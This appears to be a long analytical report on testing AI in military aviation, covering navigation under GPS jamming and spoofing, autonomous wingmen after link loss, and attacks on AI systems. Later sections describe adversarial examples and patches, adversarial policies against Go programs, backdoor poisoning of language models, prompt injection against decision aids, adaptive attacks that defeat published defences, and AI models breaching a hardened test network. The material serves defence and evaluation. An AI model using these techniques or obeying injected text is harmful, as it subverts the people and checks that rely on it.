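The judges should score plans without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them. In MASH, battle managers evaluated the tools with the developers sitting behind them. That is a good way to improve software quickly but a poor way to grade it, because failing someone's work in front of them is awkward. MASH did show every company's software through the same screen, which would make blind scoring easier because testers could hide which program was running. They would also need to put the human crews' plans into the same format.

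Crews should train on the type of problem in the test beforehand. Each crew should solve some problems without the tool and some with it, and half the crews should start with the tool, so that practice doesn't favour either method. Testers should also run the tool by itself. If the tool alone scores 97 per cent and the crew with the tool scores 90, people are rejecting good advice or changing it for the worse. None of the published results allows this comparison.

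Testers should report every tool's score and the number of problems it was tested on. The number of problems matters more than the number of options, because options for the same problem aren't independent trials. Suppose one tool's top option is valid 90 per cent of the time and another's is valid 97 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 190 independent problems for each tool to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. At 20 problems an hour, that would take nine or ten one-hour sessions, which is feasible for a programme that already runs two-week trials.

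A single validity rate also treats all errors as equal. Suppose that in every 100 plans, one tool makes three bad ones, including one that fires at a friendly aircraft. Another makes ten bad ones that each waste some fuel. The first tool has the better validity score, but most commanders would choose the second. If firing at a friendly aircraft counts as 1,000 points of harm and any other bad plan as 1, the first tool causes 1,002 points of harm per 100 plans and the second causes 10. Commanders may disagree about the weights, but publishing the errors by type would let each apply their own.

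A validity score doesn't measure how well a plan works. One valid plan may destroy the target without loss while another loses four aircraft. Ohlund said after the July trial that future experiments would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Judges will find it hard to mark answers to such problems as valid or invalid, so testers will need to run the chosen plans in simulated combat and count the targets destroyed, aircraft lost and missiles used.

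The simulated enemy should react to what the crew does, because a plan that works against a fixed script may fail against an enemy that changes its tactics. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes planned US military wargames in which Marines and other personnel will face an AI-controlled opponent with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. A similar tournament could test a decision aid by giving it to half the crews. An AI opponent can play the same battle hundreds of times, which would help testers separate good advice from luck.

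## Flying and fighting without GPS or a reliable data link

Most public tests of wingmen and decision aids have taken place with a working GPS signal and data link, and an enemy will try to disrupt both. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center reports that the Chinese military already includes jamming systems in exercises that pressure Taiwan, and argues that American doctrine and procurement have not adapted.

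### A missing signal and a false one

Jamming blocks satellite signals. Spoofing transmits fake ones with the same structure, so the receiver may calculate a false position, according to *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025) by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. Pilots usually notice jamming because the GPS position disappears. A specialist says in Aviation Week's *Spoofing* that they "may not see anything different" under spoofing.

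NBAA, the American business aviation association, describes two kinds of spoofing. In the crude kind, a stronger fake signal overpowers the real ones, and the calculated position often jumps. In the synchronised kind, the fake signal starts at the aircraft's true position and gradually moves away. This is harder to detect but also harder to do, because the spoofer has to know where the aircraft is. A specialist quoted by Aerospace Innovations says jamming can also cause a receiver near the edge of the jammer's range to give a wrong position instead of none.

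These accounts come from civil aviation, where about 1,500 flights a day encountered spoofing in mid-2024, up from 300 earlier that year, according to the GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024). Combat aircraft have better protection. *Rapid Integration, Enhanced Accuracy* (Mutz, Moore and Bush) describes US Air Force navigation trials in which five of six flights with one family of receivers used M-code, an encrypted military GPS signal. An enemy can't easily forge M-code but can still jam it, or record the real signal and rebroadcast it with a delay.

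The loss or falsification of GPS affects a wingman in several ways:

| Function | Jamming | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Formation keeping | The two aircraft's position estimates drift apart | The calculated distance to the leader may be badly wrong, with no warning |
| Geofence | The monitor can allow for growing uncertainty | The monitor enforces the fence in the wrong place |
| Target location | Errors in the wingman's own position carry over to the target | The same, but the target's position looks precise |
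| Shared tracks | One enemy aircraft may appear as two | The same, and the times attached to tracks may also be wrong |

Every receiver that picks up signals from a crude spoofer with a single transmitter calculates nearly the same position, so an F-22 and a wingman a mile apart would seem to be in the same place. A collision monitor that relied on those positions would make the wingman turn violently away from its leader, even though the leader was in no danger.

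The false times matter because GPS also supplies the time. A wingman whose clock is one second off will misplace a target flying at 300 metres per second by 300 metres. The FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, warns that GPS interference can disrupt an aircraft's clocks so that it can't log on to the data link with air traffic control. A military link that took its timing from GPS could fail for the same reason.

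### Half an hour on inertial navigation

The first substitute is already on board. An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and rotation and adds them up to work out how far the aircraft has moved. It receives no outside signal, so an enemy can't jam it, but small errors accumulate. An accelerometer that reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high produces a position error after ten minutes of

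½ × 0.001 × 600² = 180 m

Over longer flights the error grows more steadily, and engineers usually quote it in nautical miles per hour. A common figure for aircraft is one nautical mile (1,852 metres) per hour, which gives a position error of about 926 metres after 30 minutes without GPS.

Suppose a geofence monitor turns the wingman early enough to keep it 500 metres inside the fence. If all the drift is towards the fence, it would use up that margin after about 16 minutes. After half an hour, the wingman could be 426 metres outside the fence while the monitor still calculates that it is 500 metres inside.

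Mutz and colleagues report that one system exceeded its required accuracy using only inertial navigation, but they don't give the requirement or the result.

### Matching the ground to a map

A camera can correct the drift by comparing the view below with stored satellite images. In the same trials, another navigation unit kept track of its position in simulated GPS denial using only a camera system and inertial sensors. Mutz and colleagues again give no error figure, so the flights mainly show that the navigation unit and the camera system work together.

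The accuracy depends on knowing where the camera is pointing. At 20,000 feet, an error of half a degree shifts the calculated position by about 53 metres, which would still be far less than the error from half an hour of inertial drift. But cameras cannot see the ground through cloud and may not see it at night, and sea and desert have few features to match. Snow or bomb damage can make the stored image out of date.

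Terrain matching compares the rise and fall of the ground with a height map. It works in the dark and through cloud but fails over water and flat land. It also usually needs a radar altimeter, whose signal an enemy might detect.

### Magnetic maps and quantum sensors

Rocks in the crust cause small variations in the Earth's magnetic field, typically 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, in a total field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla. A navigation system can measure this pattern along its route and match it to a stored map to find the aircraft's position. The main difficulty is that the aircraft's own magnetic interference can be 100 to 1,000 times stronger than the pattern.

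The most detailed recent results come from Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS*. They work for Q-CTRL, the Australian company that makes the system. In February 2025 they flew more than 6,700 kilometres in a Cessna, comparing their system with a high-grade inertial one. "Quantum" refers to the magnetometer, which measures the field through its effect on rubidium atoms. Some of the errors at the end of flights were:

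| Flight | Speed data available | Inertial error | Magnetic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 km at 3,600 feet | Airspeed | 19,313 m | 515 m |
| 580 km at 16,000–18,000 feet | Airspeed | 40,000 m | 2,000 m |
| 300 km at 15,000–19,000 feet | Airspeed | 40,000 m | 2,000 m |
| 365 km at 3,600 feet | Velocity in three dimensions | 319 m | 22 m |

The system had help from three-dimensional velocity data when it achieved the 22-metre result. The team describes only the flights with airspeed data as being under complete denial of satellite navigation, so a wingman's planners should use the figures from those flights, 515 to 2,000 metres.

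The inertial errors are also surprisingly large. A Cessna of this type cruises at no more than about 340 kilometres an hour, so the 365-kilometre flight probably took a little over an hour. An ordinary drift of one nautical mile an hour would have produced an error of about 2 kilometres, not 19. Wind is a likely cause of the larger error, because airspeed measures movement through the air rather than over the ground. Compared with ordinary drift, magnetic navigation would have been about four times better on that flight, not 38 times, and less than twice as good on the 580-kilometre flight. It still has an advantage, because its error need not keep growing.

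Muradoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet validated their magnetic navigation system in the hard manoeuvres military aircraft make, or over water, where the magnetic pattern is often weaker. Public global maps have a resolution of about 3 kilometres and poor ocean coverage, and a powerful solar storm can mask the pattern. These are serious limitations for a wingman that might fight over the western Pacific.

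Northrop Grumman has since flown SandboxAQ's magnetic navigation on Lumberjack, a small one-way attack drone. *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the drone paired it with visual navigation. The first flight was on 11 August 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Test Flies Lumberjack One-Way Attack System With Magnet Navigation*. The pairing is sensible because different conditions degrade each method, cloud for the camera and solar storms for the magnetometer. Australian Defence Magazine reports Northrop Grumman's claim that the flight showed the drone to be jam-proof. Resisting jamming is easy for a sensor that doesn't use radio signals, so the position error would be more informative.

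### Other satellites and other aircraft

Communications satellites in low orbit can also help with navigation, though they weren't designed for it. As a satellite passes, the frequency of its signal appears to change, and the pattern of change depends on where the receiver is. In *Lightweight Pilot Estimation on LEO Satellite Signals for Enhanced SOP Navigation*, Zanirato, Curzio and colleagues (2026) measured signals from Starlink satellites for 600 seconds and calculated a position with an error of about 268 metres.

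A jet at 400 knots would travel more than 120 kilometres in that time, so it would have to combine the measurements with its own estimate of its movement. For a satellite passing overhead at an altitude of 550 kilometres, an unnoticed error of 5 metres per second in the jet's estimated speed could shift the calculated position by about 360 metres.

Coverage is another limit. *Performance Limits for Signals of Opportunity-Based Navigation* (2024) calculates that at least 20 Starlink satellites are always in view, but that figure ignores the width of their beams. Operators steer narrow beams towards customers to deliver fast data, and *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) notes that this conflicts with the broad coverage navigation needs. *Starlink Beacons for Passive LEO-Aided 9D Navigation* (2026) proposes a system for contested waters that uses the plain tones the satellites also transmit.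 All these signals arrive stronger than GPS, but an enemy can still try to jam them.

Aircraft can also measure their distance from each other. The F-22 sends a radio pulse, the wingman replies after a known delay, and the F-22 calculates the distance from the round-trip time. A timing error of 10 billionths of a second shifts the result by only 1.5 metres. Ranging would help the aircraft keep formation and would reveal a spoofer that made both appear to be in the same place, but it doesn't show where the pair is. Two jets that have both drifted 900 metres could keep perfect spacing while crossing the same geofence. Ranging also requires each aircraft to transmit, so jamming may stop it at the same time as the data link. No flight-test accuracy figures for ranging between a fighter and a CCA appear to be public.

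### Combining the estimates and testing them

Navigation computers usually combine these sources with a Kalman filter. It predicts the position from the inertial sensors, then moves the prediction towards each new measurement. The size of the move depends on how uncertain each one is:

w = σ_I²/(σ_I² + σ_M²)

Here σ_I is the standard deviation (typical size) of the inertial error, σ_M is the standard deviation of the measurement error, and w is the share of the gap that the filter closes.

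Manufacturers often quote drift as the error that half of flights stay within. If the errors are normally distributed, a drift of 926 metres corresponds to a standard deviation of about 790 metres in any one direction. If a magnetic fix with a standard deviation of 500 metres then puts the wingman 600 metres closer to the fence than the inertial system does, w is 0.71 and the filter moves the estimated position about 430 metres towards the fence. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 420 metres, which is smaller than that of either source.

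The filter's estimate must still pass an integrity test before the wingman can rely on it. Part of the test uses the predicted error. Engineers multiply its standard deviation by 3.09 to get a margin that the error toward the fence has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding. Civil aviation calls this margin the protection level and compares it with an alert limit set by the task. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system must warn or change mode, even if the true error is zero.

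With inertial navigation alone, the protection level grows by about 81 metres a minute. It passes a 500-metre alert limit after about six minutes, compared with 16 minutes in the simple calculation. The magnetic fix helps, but the protection level is then still about 1,300 metres, which exceeds the limit. Planners would have to keep the wingman farther from the fence or give it a better sensor.

The other part of the test looks at disagreement between sensors. In the example, the gap between the inertial and magnetic positions should have a standard deviation of

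√(790² + 500²) ≈ 935 m

A gap of 600 metres is therefore unremarkable. A gap of 4,000 metres is more than four standard deviations and would occur by chance about once in 50,000 tests, so the filter should reject the fix and issue a warning. With the threshold set at three standard deviations, a test every second would produce about ten false alarms an hour if the tests were independent. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss larger faults.

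Slow spoofing can defeat this test. If a spoofer moves the false position at about half a metre per second, or one nautical mile an hour, GPS and the inertial system will differ by about 900 metres after half an hour, as they would from ordinary drift. Worse, a filter that keeps correcting the inertial system with GPS will pull the inertial position off course too. The magnetic fix would barely help, because a 900-metre difference from it would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. In clear weather, a camera fix accurate to 50 metres would expose the spoofing quickly.

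NBAA (2025) warns that older GPS receivers may not recover from an attack even after the aircraft leaves the affected area, and advises crews to switch them off and on again. A wingman has no crew aboard, so its software needs a safe way to restart the receiver and a rule for when to accept GPS again. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports similar advice for pilots, who should check their position against sources other than satellites.

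To test integrity, engineers should compare the true error with the protection level throughout each flight and count every time the error exceeded the alert limit without a warning. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 3,000 independent trials without a missed warning to support a rate of 1 in 1,000. They could get many of these by replaying recorded flights with false GPS data added. They also need some flights against a real jammer, with ground radar or cameras to record the true position. Muradoğlu and colleagues withheld GPS from their navigation system and used the GPS data to measure the system's error. This measures drift well but doesn't test how a receiver behaves at the edge of a jammer's range. No alert limit for a CCA appears to be public.

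### When the link to the pilot fails

A wingman can lose contact with the pilot even when it knows its own position. Satellites offer one alternative to a direct radio link. In May 2026 an F-35 pilot used a tablet to command an airborne MQ-20 through a low-orbit satellite link, according to General Atomics (2026). The F-35 was on the ground throughout, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. If a wingman also relied on those satellites for navigation, one successful attack could cut off both its orders and its position data.

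The software first has to detect that the link has failed. Suppose the F-22 sends a message every second and jamming blocks half of them at random. A wingman that declares the link lost after five missed messages in a row will do so falsely about once a minute. If it waits for ten, false alarms will occur only about every 34 minutes, but at 400 knots it will fly 2 kilometres before reacting to a real failure.

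It then has four basic choices. The US Air Force doesn't appear to have published which ones its CCAs use or how it tests them, but each needs a different test:

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main danger | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | The pilot has approved a task that needs no further decisions, such as a radar search | Nobody can call it off | Cut the link, then send a friendly aircraft into its path |
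| Hold in a set area | The interruption is likely to be short | It wastes fuel and is easy to find | Keep the link down until the wingman must leave to get home |
| Return to base | The link stays down or fuel is low | A jammer could remove every wingman from the fight, and friendly air defences might fire on them | Cut the link and GPS together and check the route and arrival |
| Follow standing orders | The pilot expected jamming and gave instructions beforehand | The orders may no longer fit the situation | Cut the link at random points in many simulated battles and ask pilots to judge the result |

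If the link fails, a sequence of behaviours is probably better than any single one. For example, the wingman could continue for 30 seconds, hold for five minutes and then go home. Testers would have to check each change of behaviour, including what happens if the link returns halfway through. An order that the pilot sent before the failure might arrive after it no longer applies, so each order should carry an expiry time.

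The F-22 pilot also needs to know what the wingman will do. If the pilot expects it to hold but it turns for home, the two aircraft could unexpectedly end up in the same airspace.

### Which authority to fire survives

In 2012 the Department of Defense (DoD) required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft so that, if communications failed, the weapons would not choose and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. If a pilot authorised a shot at one enemy fighter and the link failed before the wingman fired, the authorisation to attack that fighter could therefore still stand, but the wingman could not pick another target.

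That sentence is missing from the 2023 directive. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, reviews the most significant changes but does not mention the removal, although he led the group that drafted the original. The practical effect may be small. The Department of Defense still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, and it lists jamming and degraded communications as possible causes of failure. But the old sentence gave testers a clear requirement that they could check by cutting the link and seeing what the weapon did. Now they have to infer that requirement from the definitions.

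The wingman's remaining authority also has limits. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A wingman with no link can't get that input, so it must stop. If it has also lost GPS, it may not be able to determine whether it is still inside the area. A cautious design would move every edge of the area inward by the protection level, or 1,300 metres if the position is uncertain by that much.

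The wingman must also still be following the right aircraft. If two fighters cross just after the link fails, its software may attach the authorised track to the wrong one. The pilot authorised an attack on a particular aircraft, and that authorisation does not transfer to another aircraft that is given the same track number. Testers should stage this crossing and count how often the wingman switches targets without withdrawing its request to shoot.

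The rules for automatic defence are less clear. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and can stop an attack. The F-22 pilot can't do that after the link fails. But the directive defines these weapons by their design, so it is uncertain whether a temporary failure would end the exemption.

Standing orders to attack any enemy fighter in an area would make the wingman an autonomous weapon, which needs senior approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), American policy doesn't prohibit such weapons. One reason to want them is that they are expected to be useful where communications fail. An air force must therefore choose between a wingman that jamming can stop from attacking and one that may choose targets when nobody can correct it. If the wingman's perception is unreliable, the first is safer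 for friendly aircraft and airliners, but it gives the enemy a strong reason to jam.

### No public test under jamming

No known public account describes an autonomous wingman or AI air-combat pilot flying against live jamming. Air forces may have run such tests in secret because the results would help an enemy choose its jammers.

Neither the CCA formation flight that Stassis reported nor the F-22 trial that D'Urso described is known to have involved jamming. The US Navy's December 2025 demonstration focused on coordination between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to Seapower's *Navy Demonstrates AI-enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026).

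The closest public test is probably Saab's trial of the Centaur agent, in which the team cut off data from the command network during some runs. But the aircraft had a pilot aboard, and withholding data is much simpler than jamming, which can delay some messages, block others and affect GPS at the same time.

Before testers use a jammer, they could have software cut the link at a random moment on routine CCA flights and record what the wingman did and whether it still tried to fire. If 300 independent cuts produced no unauthorised request or simulated shot, the 3/n rule would support a failure rate of no more than about 1 per cent under those conditions. Cutting GPS as well on half of the flights would show whether the two losses together cause failures that neither causes alone.

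## Deception and tampering by an adversary

Pilots usually notice jamming, but a deceived wingman can keep flying and reporting as if nothing were wrong. An enemy can deceive it by spoofing GPS, for example. Researchers have also attacked learned software itself, through five points of entry that each require different things of an enemy.

| Point of entry | What the enemy does | When |
|---|---|---|
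| The scene | Changes how an object looks to a sensor | During the fight |
| The opponent's behaviour | Flies in a way that the tactics network handles badly | During the fight, after long preparation |
| Training data | Gets false examples into the collection | Months or years earlier |
| Software supply chain | Alters code or a trained network on its way to the aircraft | Before any update |
| Text and messages | Writes something that a language model will read | During planning or the fight |

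### Why a faint pattern can mislead a classifier

An image classifier turns pixel values into a score. In the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a pixel's brightness from 0 to 1 and each w is a trained weight. Suppose a positive score favours "fighter", a negative score favours "decoy", and a score of 3 means the classifier is 95 per cent sure it sees a fighter. The image is grey and measures 256 by 256 pixels, so n is 65,536, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01.

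Now somebody changes every pixel by 0.01, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where it is negative. Every change pushes the score down, by a total of

65,536 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 6.6

The score is now about −3.6, so the classifier assigns a 97 per cent probability to the object being a decoy. A person would probably see no difference in the image. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only √65,536 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.03, because most of the changes to the score would cancel out. A classifier can therefore pass every test on noisy images and still fail on a pattern that is no stronger than the noise.

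Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks, though more complicated than a weighted sum, respond to small changes enough like one to have the same weakness. An attacker needs the network's weights to calculate the best pattern, but a pattern made for one network often works on another that learned from similar data, though less reliably.

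### Range, angle and a second sensor

An enemy can't normally edit the images another side's camera captures, so it has to change the object being photographed. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested how much of an attack's effect remains when a digital pattern is printed. They designed patterns on a computer to hide cars from YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, then printed the patterns and photographed the cars from above.

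In digital tests, strips around the car worked best, cutting the detector's score for the presence of a car by 85.5 per cent on average. In the real photographs, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof worked better than the strips because it stayed in view, and it cut the score by 66 to 80 per cent. Simulating bad weather while designing the patterns did not reliably improve them.

Whether a detector misses an object with a lowered score depends on its reporting threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9, the roof sheet would reduce that to between 0.18 and 0.31. A detector set to report anything above 0.5 would miss the car, while one set at 0.15 would still report it, along with more false alarms. Woo and Lee also assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, so their result is closer to a worst case than a forecast. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals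 for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) restricts its designs to colours that printers can reproduce, a real-world limit that can only weaken an attack.

Air combat takes place at much longer range. At 20 kilometres, each pixel of an infrared camera that spreads a 2-degree view across 640 pixels covers about 1.1 metres, so a 15-metre fighter is 14 pixels long and Woo and Lee's roof sheet would shrink to a single pixel. Because the camera measures heat, a pattern of coloured inks may also hardly show up. In much of the published work on radar, researchers avoid these difficulties by altering stored radar images on a computer.

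Older forms of deception are probably a greater danger to a wingman. A decoy with a heat source and a radar reflector can fool a perception network even if the adversary knows nothing about the network's weights.

Cross-checking between sensors helps only if the same trick can't fool both. Suppose an enemy can fool the camera 30 per cent of the time and the radar 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, a decoy fools both 3 per cent of the time. A decoy built to fool both could succeed close to 10 per cent of the time.

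The rule for combining the sensors also matters. If the wingman requests a shot only when both sensors report a fighter, decoys have a harder time, but a real fighter can escape by fooling either one. At the same rates, it would succeed in

1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37 per cent

of cases. If a report from either sensor is enough, the two figures swap over. Engineers have to decide whether shooting at a decoy is worse than missing a fighter, and the answer may differ between an escort mission and the defence of a base.

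### What the image defences guarantee

The most common defence is adversarial training. Developers generate misleading images during training and give the network the right labels for them. This often works well against the kind of attack they generated, but it does not guarantee protection against other kinds, and it usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

Certified robustness does come with a guarantee. Solvers can provide one for some networks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter offered a method that suits larger ones in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The computer adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If that label wins a share p of the copies, no change smaller than

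R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. (The computer estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.)

With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.99, R is about 1.16. The faint pattern in the earlier example has a size of 256 × 0.01 = 2.56, so the guarantee would not cover it, but it would cover the same pattern at 45% of the strength. A printed patch that changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each has a size of 5, more than four times R.

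Other researchers have designed certificates against patch attacks. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers one part of the image at a time and checks whether the label changes. It correctly labelled 83.9 per cent of photographs in a test with 1,000 categories. For 62.1 per cent of the photographs, it could prove that the label would stay correct wherever an attacker put a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image. The proof does not extend to larger patches. None of these certificates protects against decoys, because a decoy is a different object rather than a small change to a known image.

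### Beating a champion by playing badly

An enemy can also mislead a tactics network by the way he flies, even if every sensor reading is accurate. Researchers call an opponent trained to do this an adversarial policy, and the best-known case comes from the board game Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) stopped KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, from learning any further. They then trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well.

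The attacker wins by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it can no longer save the stones. The same method beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, had won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

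KataGo had learned mainly by playing against copies of itself. Those games rarely produced this odd position, so the network had little practice in it. Thousands of test games against normal opponents would have missed the fault because they, too, would rarely have produced the position.

The obvious repair is to train KataGo against the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions with that training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

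- training on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions
- repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each learned to beat the other's latest version
- a different network architecture

Some of these defences stopped the attacks that researchers already knew about, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring, so the programs had apparently learned to recognise particular traps but not the general idea behind them. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be one of the easier settings for building a robust AI, because the task is narrow and the programs are extremely strong on average. The usual fix failed even in these favourable conditions, though later programs may do better.

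### Does an AI fighter pilot share the weakness?

Air-combat agents may share this weakness because developers usually train them through self-play too. The agents that beat F-16 pilots in simulation were strong on average, as KataGo was. The weakness also appears outside board games. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, where a robot had to run past a blocker, the new blocker won by collapsing and writhing on the ground. The runner had never seen anything like it and often fell over without being touched.

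There are also good reasons to expect such attacks to be harder in air combat. Wang and colleagues could play KataGo as often as they liked, whereas an enemy can't fly a million practice fights against the software of an FQ-44. A pilot who flies strangely near an armed wingman may be shot down before the trick works, while a Go player can make a strange move and wait without losing anything. Gleave and colleagues also found that the attack worked better when the victim took in more numbers about its opponent. The agents in DARPA's 2023 dogfights took in fewer than 100, which may have made them harder to confuse.

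An enemy could get around its lack of access to the wingman's software. Air forces want uncrewed wingmen partly because losing some is acceptable, and an enemy could try to recover the software from a wreck. It could also steal the software from a supplier, or develop a trick against its own imitation and hope it works on the real system, as a trick found against one Go program worked on others. Frequent updates would make a stolen copy out of date, though the Go results suggest that a retrained network may keep the same kind of flaw.

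Air-combat agents probably have blind spots of this sort, because self-play gives them little practice against opponents unlike themselves. An enemy would have a harder time finding and exploiting these blind spots than a Go player has with those of a Go program. No air force appears to have published a test that would settle the question.

Such a test would require fairly few resources. Developers could freeze each release and train a new opponent solely to beat it, using only manoeuvres a real aircraft can fly. They should report whether the opponent ever won half its fights and, if so, how much training that took. A release that an opponent can match after 10,000 practice fights is more vulnerable than one that no opponent has matched after 100 million, even if both releases beat every ordinary opponent.

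### Poisoned and staged data

An enemy that can influence the training data can plant a fault in the network before the aircraft is built. In a backdoor attack, the network learns to behave normally unless it encounters a trigger, such as a particular marking or phrase. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so running more of them won't expose the fault.

An adversary may need surprisingly little bad data to corrupt a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler fault might need more documents. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on a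 large dataset to dilute a few bad documents.

The main defence is data provenance, a record of where each item came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. Developers can store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which will no longer match if anyone alters even one pixel. A matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since developers recorded it, but not that its contents were accurate then.

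Audits help only a little. If 250 of 10 million images are poisoned and inspectors check a random 1 per cent of the collection, they have about a 92 per cent chance of drawing at least one poisoned image, but they may see nothing wrong with it.

An enemy air force can also supply misleading data without breaking into any system. It knows that its rivals record its radar signals in peacetime, and air forces commonly reserve some radar modes for war. A perception network trained on those recordings will learn an inaccurate representation of the enemy's aircraft, even if the provenance of every recording is fully documented.

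### Instructions hidden in a report

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a document that reads like an instruction. This is called prompt injection. A decision aid for battle management might read intelligence reports, chat messages or transcripts of intercepted radio calls, and an enemy could supply some of that text.

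An enemy message that gives the wrong position for a bomber can deceive a human as easily as a machine. Prompt injection is worse than such a false report because the injected text can change what the aid does with everything else it reads, including correct reports.

Attackers can adapt to a model trained to ignore such orders, as they did to the repairs to KataGo. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

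A safer approach is to limit what the text can affect. A separate program could read each report and pass on only a position, a time and an aircraft type from a fixed list. The enemy could then insert a false position but not an order, and the aid could compare the position with radar tracks. However, the aid would lose any information that doesn't fit this format, such as a warning that the source has been unreliable. Digital signatures would also help with messages between aircraft by showing that the sender has the right key, although a captured wingman may have one.

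### Red teams, from GARD to SABER

An air force can also hire a red team to attack its own systems. The team's findings are valuable, but if it finds nothing, that guarantees very little, since the enemy may be more skilled or have more time.

DARPA began with defences, announcing Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to look for protection against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time. The programme produced Armory, a public testbed for trying attacks and defences under the same conditions, and supported a public library of attack and defence software. Researchers also released more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. DARPA began handing the results to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024. The tools made defences much easier to compare, but the programme did not produce a broad guarantee of robustness.

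The current programme, SABER, aims mainly to find out how much these attacks matter in the field. DARPA says that researchers have usually tested them in far more controlled conditions than a battlefield, and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The operational risk is therefore largely unknown, which is a reason to avoid both alarm and complacency.

DARPA's call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, covers both ground and air vehicles. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which answers bidders' questions, adds that the red team must consider effects on several sensors. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the target system, so that testers can see how much inside knowledge matters. A bidder in the FAQ describes the ground vehicle as having colour cameras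 and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, and the uncrewed aircraft as having colour and thermal cameras. Neither list includes radar, so good results would only partly apply to a wingman that fights beyond visual range.

Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, is most concerned about an enemy that combines several kinds of attack, according to DARPA. For example, an enemy could jam the data link so the F-22 can't share its tracks, then show the wingman a decoy. A wingman that had passed separate tests against jamming and decoys might still fail against both at once.

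*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems to develop attack techniques and tools. No results from SABER appear to be public.

### Breaking into the network instead

An enemy that can replace a neural network may not need to trick it. Mission autonomy software passes through vendors' development computers, shared code libraries and update servers before it reaches an aircraft. An intruder on one of those computers could alter the software for a whole fleet.

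AI has made such break-ins cheaper. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute built it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

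| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in 12 independent runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. Even that rate would give a defender little reassurance when an attempt costs $168. As recently as April, the first model to complete an easier, weakly defended network succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

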